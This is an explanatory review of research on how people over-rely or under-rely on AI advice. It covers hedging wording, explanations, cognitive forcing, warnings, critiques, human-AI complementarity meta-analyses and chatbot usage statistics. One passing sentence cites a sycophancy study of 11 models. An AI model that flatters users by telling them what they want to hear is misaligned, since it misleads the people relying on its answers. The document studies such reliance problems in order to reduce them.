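Hedging every answer would be simple, and it would protect people from some mistakes. It would also lead them to reject more right answers. The medical experiment makes it possible to estimate both effects. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, adding a hedge to a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48%, but adding one to a right answer lowered it from 95% to 83%. If people always reacted this way, their overall accuracy would be:

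| | AI right half the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 64% | 89% |
| A hedge on every answer | 66% | 80% |
| A hedge on wrong answers only | 71% | 90% |

Hedging every answer improves people's accuracy slightly when the AI is wrong half the time, but lowers it by nine percentage points when the AI is usually right. First-person hedges would lower it less, by about two points, because they lead people to reject fewer right answers.

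People would not always react this way. If every answer had a hedge, they would probably learn to ignore it, as operators learn to ignore frequent false alarms. If hedges appeared mostly on wrong answers, people would have good reason to take them more seriously than they took the random ones. The table therefore probably understates the advantage of hedging selectively.

Developers can realistically aim for wording that varies with the chance of error, but they can't have a model hedge only its wrong answers, because that would require knowing which ones are wrong. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and hedges eight, of which four are wrong. Without the hedges, each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and under the costs in the earlier example no check is worthwhile. With them, the user has good reason to check the eight hedged answers, half of which are wrong, and accept the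 other 92, of which only one is wrong. If a check finds 60% of errors, those eight checks will catch two or three of the five mistakes.

For this to work, the model has to assign lower probabilities to its wrong answers, its wording has to match those probabilities, and readers have to understand the wording as intended. A model that said "I'm not sure" whenever its probability was low could still mislead a lawyer if it assigned a high probability to an invented quotation.

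Researchers have begun to measure the wording more systematically. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), they had a model write the same answer at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to a refusal to answer. People then rated the sentences, and the researchers used the resulting dataset to compare how different models express confidence. In May 2026, when *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* appeared, researchers were still studying whether hedging phrases reliably reflect a model's confidence.

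None of the user experiments described here tested whether a 2026 model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. The models that Steyvers and colleagues studied are several generations old, and their accuracy and wording may differ from those of current models. The same is true of the 11 models in the sycophancy study, which included GPT-4o. The findings about readers will probably hold for longer, because they concern how people respond to a hedge, a link or a long paragraph, whichever model produced it.

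## Explanations, warnings and other designs meant to reduce overreliance

An explanation could help people reject an AI's wrong answers by showing them where its reasoning fails. For example, a doctor can discard a diagnosis after seeing that the AI based it on a flaw in the scan. This hope motivates much of the research on *explainable AI*, which aims to build systems that give reasons for their outputs or show which parts of a case influenced them.

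But people may assume an AI is competent just because it gives an explanation, and accept its answer without examining the reasons. They then accept more right answers and also more wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they tested ChatGPT's plausible explanations on factual questions.

### Explanations that persuade

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations worked, because people who had them made better decisions than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and about 75% with the AI's help, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow such an AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they ignored its explanations.

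Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions.

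In the beer review task, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. In the beer and law school tasks, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Even explanations that the researchers wrote or selected themselves didn't significantly improve accuracy.

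The book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were ones that people working alone rarely made, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and became more careful.

The researchers also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. As with hedges, doubting an answer does little to improve accuracy unless people can find a better one.

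In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman blames much of this record on researchers who never specify what decision an explanation should improve. She notes that highlighting parts of a case can only help people notice something they missed, so it would not help an ideal decision-maker, who would already have drawn everything useful from the case. She argues that researchers should work out how much anyone could gain from the details of each case before they test an explanation. If 95 of 100 patients need the same drug, for example, a doctor who always prescribes it is right 95% of the time, and even a perfect explanation could add only five percentage points. An experiment that found no benefit in such a task would reveal little about the explanation.

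### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. If so, explanations should help when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone.

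Five studies of 731 people tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide and very tedious to solve. Overall accuracy also rose in the largest mazes, so people had not simply become more suspicious of everything the AI suggested.

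The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When the AI gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero, but the result suggests people rarely follow advice they can plainly see is wrong. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

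These results fit those of Bansal and colleagues. Checking an argument about a law school question requires reading the question and thinking it through, which is most of the work of answering it. The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every mistake left a visible sign. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may not contain one. A link to the exact passage that supports a claim is more like the highlighted route, if the passage is real and the user opens it.

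### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept the AI's advice. Doctors already use similar methods, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions:

- people chose an answer, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds
- people waited 30 seconds for the advice
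- people saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave bad advice on a quarter of the meals. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient. The middle column combines two groups who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, one of which also saw a confidence figure.

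| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who had forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also barely changed accuracy over all meals, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing would therefore be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

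The three versions did not differ significantly, so a designer could reasonably choose the least annoying one. With a 30-second wait, someone who receives 100 suggestions a day at work would spend 50 minutes waiting, mostly for advice that was right.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They base this on a correlation in which people did best on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system least. The designs' average ratings differed much less than this suggests. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but were only slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), a difference that was not statistically significant. Part of the correlation may reflect differences between people, since those who distrust an AI are less likely to accept its mistakes.

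The benefits also varied with *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among low scorers, it rose from 3% to about 6%, which could have been chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is mixed, because both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient. The high scorers were also the ones who liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

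*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later experiment with a more serious decision, in which 373 participants made psychiatric judgements of a patient's risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on these judgements. The designs did worst among people who scored low on need for cognition, as Buçinca and colleagues' results would suggest.

### Newer tests with language models

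*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found the same trade-off between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice when it tested designs for language models. In the study, 400 people answered law school reasoning questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar. Everyone answered first and then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong. One group saw the advice unchanged. The others saw it with a warning, with its uncertain words highlighted, or as hints from which they had to work out the recommended answer.

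The designs reduced overreliance, but generally by making people accept less advice of every kind. In both tasks, hints helped people keep their own answers when these were better than the AI's, though using the hints took significantly longer. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they had made the wrong choice between their own answer and the AI's, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen well.

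All four groups answered before seeing any advice, which is one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs. Bo and colleagues chose this procedure partly because showing advice immediately can produce artificially high overreliance among online workers with no stake in the task. Their results therefore measure the effect of each design when added to answering first, and might understate its effect in a chatbot that answers immediately.

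With longer tasks, people may need to judge the AI's plan as well as its answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a mistake, such as a missing or irrelevant step. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

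People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest mistakes, and people who considered changes missed the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, which had a "Proceed" button instead. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is too strong if it didn't clearly do better than the control. Asking about assumptions did not make the tasks feel more demanding, so it at least seems worth testing further. Users rated the questions about changes as more helpful, though people who answered them caught fewer mistakes.

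A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups in the opposite order, with the assumptions group giving the least accurate feedback. It also reverses the finding that people were less accurate on the tasks with mistakes. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong feedback instead of right feedback. In that case, asking about assumptions would have led to significantly more accurate feedback than asking no questions. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against asking about assumptions.

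### Confidence figures and general warnings

A confidence percentage next to each answer is quick to read and, unlike an explanation, can directly indicate which answers are doubtful. But in the meal experiment, people who saw "The AI is X % confident in its suggestion" on uncertain cases did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Bansal and colleagues' participants did well with confidence figures, but everyone who had the AI's help saw them, so the experiment can't show how much the figures contributed. The figures also have to match how often the model is right. Bansal and colleagues' model matched poorly, and they had to correct its confidence figures before showing them to anyone.

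Designers can also tell users how accurate a system is overall. According to Liao's slides for the Origen Workshop, this helps people decide how much to rely on the system in general, but the effect weakens once they have seen how well it performs.

Many chatbots carry a permanent notice that AI-generated content may be incorrect. In Microsoft's *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a researcher at the company calls this the "warning sticker" strategy and describes it as partially useful, since people seem to have learned the message. The notice is the same for every answer and does not mention that an answer may be incomplete.

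The evidence on warnings is mixed. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a warning was the only design that improved appropriate reliance, but it did so only for the law school questions, of which there were only two. They also cite a classroom study in which a warning reduced students' reliance on a language model's wrong guidance. By contrast, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

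*The Transparency Trap* (2026) goes further and claims in its title that disclaimers create overconfidence. That claim needs better evidence, because 52 mostly young and highly educated people rated their own trust, and the study did not measure whether they had noticed the disclaimer. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of disclaimers after months of use, when people may have stopped noticing them.

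### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting could direct people's attention to the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong, so they don't have to check all of it. Designers often choose these parts using the probability the model assigned to each word. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu for Microsoft, describes an experiment in which people researched cars with a language model. Highlighting low-probability words more than doubled participants' accuracy, especially when the model was wrong, without making the tool less pleasant to use.

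The same method did not significantly help programmers complete code. A model may assign a low probability to a word because there were several good ways to write the line, which is unrelated to whether the code works. The experiment also tested highlighting the parts that programmers were likely to need to edit. With these highlights, programmers finished faster, made more targeted changes and produced code that passed more tests.

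In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect of the three designs and lowered people's opinion of the advice. The method may have suited the car task better because a wrong number in a specification is a single item that people can check, while an error in a logical argument may not correspond to any particular word. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting places where an explanation contradicts itself, though this would not catch an answer that is consistent but wrong.

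### Critiques and second opinions

An AI can also argue against its own answer, or a second system can criticise that answer. This makes checking easier by giving the user a specific problem to look for. In one experiment that Passi and colleagues describe, critiques written by an AI helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries. In another, people checked factual claims, and seeing arguments on both sides improved their accuracy by about 20% where the ordinary one-sided explanation was wrong.

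Independent background information works in a similar way. If someone asks for an accomplished Canadian singer and a model names Johnny Cash, a note that Cash was American exposes the mistake. Passi and colleagues report that people agreed with 47% of wrong answers when they had background information, compared with 61% when they didn't. But the information also made people more confident in their judgements when it was itself incorrect.

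A critique can help users find more mistakes, but it may also criticise correct answers. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a critic objects to seven of the ten wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones. The user sees 25 objections, 18 of them mistaken. This is still much better than checking 100 answers if she can judge each objection quickly, but otherwise she may reject good answers or stop reading the objections. Passi and colleagues warn that critiques can lead to underreliance by lowering people's opinion of the output.

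A critic built on the same model may also miss the same errors, and people could then feel reassured about a wrong answer because the critic didn't flag it. A system trained on different data, or one that checks claims against a database, would be less likely to share the original model's mistakes.

### Training users

Training could teach people what mistakes an AI makes and how to find them, without slowing down every decision. But people have to remember the lesson when a plausible answer appears. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompting doctors during diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand. In Skitka's simulated flights, people who were taught about both kinds of automation error followed fewer wrong instructions but were no better at noticing events the aid had missed.

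General lessons about how language models work may help people form sensible expectations, but they don't show which answer is wrong. Practice on real mistakes with immediate feedback seems more promising, judging by how Bansal and colleagues' participants coped with the AI's errors on book reviews. But that experiment did not test training directly, and practice on obvious errors might not prepare people for subtle ones. Passi and colleagues note that novices will probably need more help than experts, who already have the knowledge to check an output. A trained novice may know to verify an answer but still be unable to do it.

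### Microsoft's design goals

Microsoft has turned research of this kind into guidance for people who build AI products. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, set out three goals, which they derived from obstacles to appropriate reliance that they had observed in several studies:

- give users a realistic idea of what the system can do, roughly how it works and what mistakes it makes
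- signal to users when they should verify an output
- make verification easier

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* applies these goals in two stages. A product team first examines what mistakes the AI makes, how hard they are to spot, what harm they could do and who will use the product. The framework suggests imagining the news headline if things go wrong, such as "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data." The team then chooses designs for each goal. It might explain the system's limits when someone first opens the product, highlight uncertain words or ask for confirmation, and place sources where users will find them.

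The goals closely match the checking rule, since the first two improve the user's estimate of the chance of error and the third makes checking easier. They do less to change who bears the loss from a mistake or whether an employer allows time for checking.

Microsoft limits the framework to products whose output draws on a reliable source that answers can be checked against, such as a company database or web search results. It adds that the risk is higher when an AI can act before the user can review the action, as agents often can. In the framework, Microsoft repeats its advice to test every design with users but gives no results showing how much overreliance fell in its own products.

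### How the designs compare

Most entries below are based on one or two experiments, usually with people who had little at stake. "Lower" means people accepted less of the advice, which helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right.

| Design | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that argues for the answer | Often higher | Higher | Can make mistakes more convincing |
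| Explanation that exposes errors | Lower in hard mazes, no clear change in easier ones | No sign of a loss, since overall accuracy rose in hard mazes | Few tasks allow errors to be this visible |
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | Lower with meals, but forcing failed in psychiatric judgements | Probably lower | Extra time and a more complex system |
| Hints instead of a direct answer | Lower | Generally lower | Significantly more time |
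| Questions about an AI's plan | No clear change from having no questions | No clear change | An extra step, with no measurable rise in effort |
| Numerical confidence | No clear change when added to an explanation | No clear change when added to an explanation | Requires accurate confidence figures |
| General warning | Lower in some experiments | Generally lower, with a net benefit on two law school questions | Almost none at first, but people may learn to ignore it |
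| Highlighted doubtful words | Lower for car research, little effect elsewhere | Unclear | Can draw attention to harmless words |
| Critique or background information | Lower | Unclear, with a risk of underreliance | More to read, and some objections will be mistaken |
| User training | Lower for wrong instructions, no change for missed events | Unclear | Training time, and people may forget the lesson |

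## Whether people with AI outperform people or AI alone

A company deciding whether to give its staff an AI tool can compare their work with the tool and without it. If it is deciding whether the staff should stay involved at all, it also needs to know how well the AI does alone. Researchers therefore use two comparisons:

*Gain over the person = score of the person with AI − score of the person alone*

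*Gain over the better partner = score of the person with AI − score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher*

When the gain over the better partner is positive, the pair has achieved *complementarity*, meaning that a person with an AI does better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows how the two comparisons can disagree. Participants did several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each:

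| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gain over the person | Gain over the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

A manager who compared people's work with the AI only to their own earlier work would conclude that the AI helped in both tasks, and helped more with the hotel reviews. But the AI alone would have judged those reviews more accurately than people did with its help. In the earlier 100-case example, the person got ten more answers right with the AI, but the pair got no more right than the AI alone.

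### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments that scored performance differently. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

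The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Pairs with a stronger AI therefore tended to perform between the two, as with the hotel reviews. Results varied so much between experiments that these averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

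The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did 0.19 better. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to rule out an average gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work requires both coming up with ideas, which people may do better, and filling in routine details, which an AI can do as well or better. In a decision task, the person and the AI usually each make the whole decision, and the person then picks one.

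Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not generative, so the result could have been out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same as before, with people using AI doing 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of people or AI alone.

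The estimated shortfall is less certain than the number of papers suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person added anything. Excluding unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably scarce. Experiments with stronger models might show a larger shortfall, if the earlier pattern holds.

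Evidence from specific professions is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Its estimate of the effect on diagnostic accuracy came from two of these and was compatible with anything from a large harm to a very large benefit. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

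### From a model's score to what its users achieve

In a typical experiment from the 2024 review, the AI gives its recommendation on a case and the person decides what to do with it. A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user types, so a model can do well on a benchmark, where it sees the full question, but badly with a user who leaves half of it out.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured this gap directly in *ChatBench*, which produced the dataset that Kong and colleagues later used. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b alone on 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, then had online workers answer the same questions by chatting with one of the models. The workers could phrase their messages however they liked and earned ten cents for each right answer.

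The models' scores were a poor guide to how their users did. When a model had to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, its accuracy differed from its users' by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting it answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. On its own, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama, but its users scored only nine points higher than Llama's when they went straight to the chatbot, and five points higher when they answered before consulting it. A company that compared the two models only by their own scores would overestimate how much its staff would gain from the better one.

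To find out where users lost the advantage, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. In more than 300 conversations about these questions, the user still gave a wrong answer:

| What GPT-4o did in the conversation | Share of these conversations |
|---|---|
| Gave the right answer, which the user did not submit | 36% |
| Gave no clear answer | 43% |
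| Gave a wrong answer | 21% |

In nearly two thirds of these failures, the user never saw a right answer to accept. In 69% of them, the user's first message was not a close copy of the question, and was often a related but ambiguous one, such as a mathematics problem missing a crucial number. The exact shares are uncertain because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations. Still, they suggest that teaching people to trust the model more would fix only a minority of these failures.

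Talking to the model helped much more often than it hurt. Among people who answered before talking to it, the conversation led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Users also got some right answers on questions that the model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of those cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the way the user asked may have helped.

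The gap was smaller in the reanalysis by Kong and colleagues, which covered only people who answered before consulting the model and conversations in which the model gave a clear answer. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time and its users 85.1%. Llama's users did about as well as Llama alone. The gap was smaller partly because the reanalysis left out conversations without a clear answer from the model, the largest group of failures that Chang and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

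Losing information in conversation matters more when the question is about someone's health. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A person who types "I feel dizzy" may have skipped lunch, or may also have weakness on one side of the body, which calls for emergency care. If she doesn't mention the weakness and the chatbot's replies don't prompt her to, the model's medical knowledge won't help her.

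The model can also be wrong when it has the facts. In another study cited in *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, assessed written cases and recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. A medically sound reply can still leave a patient unsure what to do if it mixes reassurance with warnings. *CARE-Bench* tests only models, so it can't show how often people misread such replies.

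Researchers sometimes replace users with a second model that simulates them, which is cheaper but can hide how often people leave out information the AI needs. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), people worked with AI agents on planning tasks such as assigning nurses to shifts. After the agent produced a faulty plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated user not adjusted to match real people left it out 7% of the time.

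### What complementarity needs

A person and an AI can correct each other only if they make different mistakes, and even then the person has to tell which of them is right. The pair outperforms both partners if, in the cases where only one of them is right, the person picks the right answer more often than the stronger partner gives it.

This can be applied to the hotel reviews and the birds, assuming that the person and the AI made their mistakes independently. With the reviews, exactly one of them would be right in about 48% of cases, and the AI would be right in 69% of those. People's final accuracy implies that they picked the right answer in about 60% of those cases, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. With the birds, the person would be right in 61% of the cases where only one of them was, and people picked the right answer in about 86% of those cases.

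The bar was therefore slightly lower for the birds, but the main difference is that people were much better at choosing. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' preferred explanation, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes research in which the best performers were better at rejecting an AI's wrong advice, while people of middling ability gained most when the AI's errors complemented their skills.

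The calculation assumes that the person chooses between two existing answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a pair can also exchange information and reach an answer that neither had proposed. The pair could then do better than if the person always chose the better of the two original answers.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Anthropic's model Sonnet on 3,957 questions, such as whether a factual claim is true, whether an agent's plan is safe and whether a model is being deceptive. Three people judged each question, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet. The people and Sonnet often made mistakes on different questions, with only the people right on 12.7% and only Sonnet right on 15.5%. Always choosing the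 correct answer when they disagreed would therefore have scored 78.0%.

When only one of the human and Sonnet was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time, so a rule for choosing between their answers had to be right in just over 55% of those cases to beat Sonnet overall. The researchers tried several such rules, mostly based on how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, the best rule for each still scored 0.3 points below the better partner on average, with gains in some combinations and losses in others.

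Showing people the AI's suggestions did not solve the problem either. On questions Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while people who saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, were right only 20.6% of the time. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right. The suggestions made their mistakes more like the AI's, which is a serious drawback if their job is to catch its errors.

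These tasks were also unusually favourable to people, because Shi and colleagues selected ones on which AI models scored below 70%. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found less to gain from combining people and AI in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where the AI had a bigger lead. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of questions correctly and people 49.9%, and only 8.9% of questions were answered correctly by people but not by the model. The best rule for combining the two scored 69.3%, and the study had almost no chance of reliably detecting a gain that small.

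The participants in both studies were paid online raters, not specialists, and most had no chance to learn when the AI tended to fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this lack of opportunity to learn is a common flaw. They found that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice.

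Among results where the AI gave explanations, a person and an AI together did about 0.3 better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback, and 0.31 worse when they did not. The gain with feedback comes from only 24 results and could be zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the difference may come from other differences between the experiments. Still, an explanation is plausibly more useful to someone who has seen which explanations accompanied mistakes.

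Another approach is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task, so that nobody has to choose between two complete answers. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, though they ran many such comparisons and treat this one as exploratory. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts in advance. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that people do better at parts that require understanding context or emotional intelligence, and AI does better at repetitive or data-heavy parts. That is a sensible starting point for dividing work, but it needs rechecking as models improve.

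### Whether stronger AI removes the human contribution

As an AI improves, it leaves fewer mistakes for anyone to correct, and it becomes harder to know when to overrule it. The table shows this for a person who is right 70% of the time, again assuming independent mistakes:

| AI's accuracy | Most the person could add by choosing perfectly | How often she must choose correctly, when only one is right, to beat the better partner |
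|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 points | more than 50% |
| 80% | 14 points | more than 63% |
| 90% | 7 points | more than 79% |
| 99% | 0.7 points | more than 97.7% |

Independence is an optimistic assumption, because questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Someone who overrules a 99% accurate AI whenever she feels fairly sure will almost certainly make the results worse. Similarly, in Kong and colleagues' model of overlap and trust, a strong enough AI outperforms any human-AI pair in which the person ignores the evidence the two share.

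The argument is therefore strong for questions that have a right answer, contain all the necessary information and are much easier for the AI than for the person. Many benchmark questions are like this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models did better than novices without them, but worse than the models alone on many of the tests. The researchers suggest that they may have done worse than the models partly because they relied on them too little. If the only aim is the highest average score on such questions, the novice should leave them to the model.

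Average scores, however, treat all mistakes alike. Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, two of them disastrous. A reviewer prevents one of the disasters but introduces 20 ordinary mistakes, so the total rises to 39. If a disaster does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, the AI alone does 218 units of harm and the AI with the reviewer does 138. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person might be worth including in radiology and bail decisions for this reason. But the benefit depends on the reviewer noticing rare disasters, which people are bad at when a system usually works.

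The argument is weakest when the person knows something that the AI doesn't. *From Questions to Decisions* tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks. When facts were missing, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start. This shows that skill at planning can't make up for not knowing, for example, that a nurse is on leave. The researchers removed the facts deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often real requests are incomplete.

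A stronger AI could reduce even this contribution by asking better questions or finding the facts itself. If it can read the hospital's leave records, nobody needs to tell it who is away. People would then supply only what no record contains, such as something they saw that morning or a change of plan they haven't written down.

People's goals are harder for AI to replace. Two nursing rotas may both cover every shift, with one sharing night work equally and the other giving it to the nurses who want the extra pay. An AI may predict very well which rota the nurses would prefer, but its prediction is right only if it matches what they want. Until somebody establishes what they want, the AI's rota can't be scored against theirs. The 2024 meta-analysis also excluded tasks that either the person or the AI could not do alone, so the average shortfall it found is weak evidence about work in which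 the AI needs a person to supply the goal or the facts.

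## What long use does to habits, dependence and skill

Most experiments on reliance last a single session, but many people use AI every week for years. Over that time, they may learn where a model tends to fail and get better at using it. They may also stop doing the work that taught them to recognise a bad answer. AI companies' usage records cover far more people than any experiment, but they contain only what happened inside the chat, so they give limited evidence about either change.

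### What people ask for

OpenAI classifies a million messages a month from adults with individual ChatGPT accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, gives these figures from the data:

| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health questions | 26.1% | 28.1% |
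| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Total use has grown, so a falling share doesn't mean fewer people ask for something. The sample leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so programming's share may have fallen partly because programmers moved to tools the data don't cover.

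People also ask for help with judgement at work. Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) reports that making decisions was the largest category of American work requests, at 21.6%, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. This matters for reliance because a bad decision is usually harder to spot than a badly edited paragraph.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) separates *asking* ChatGPT for information from *doing*, which means having it produce something or perform a task. People are more than twice as likely to be "doing" at work as outside it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). How much they delegate also depends on the product. Anthropic found that producing a blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

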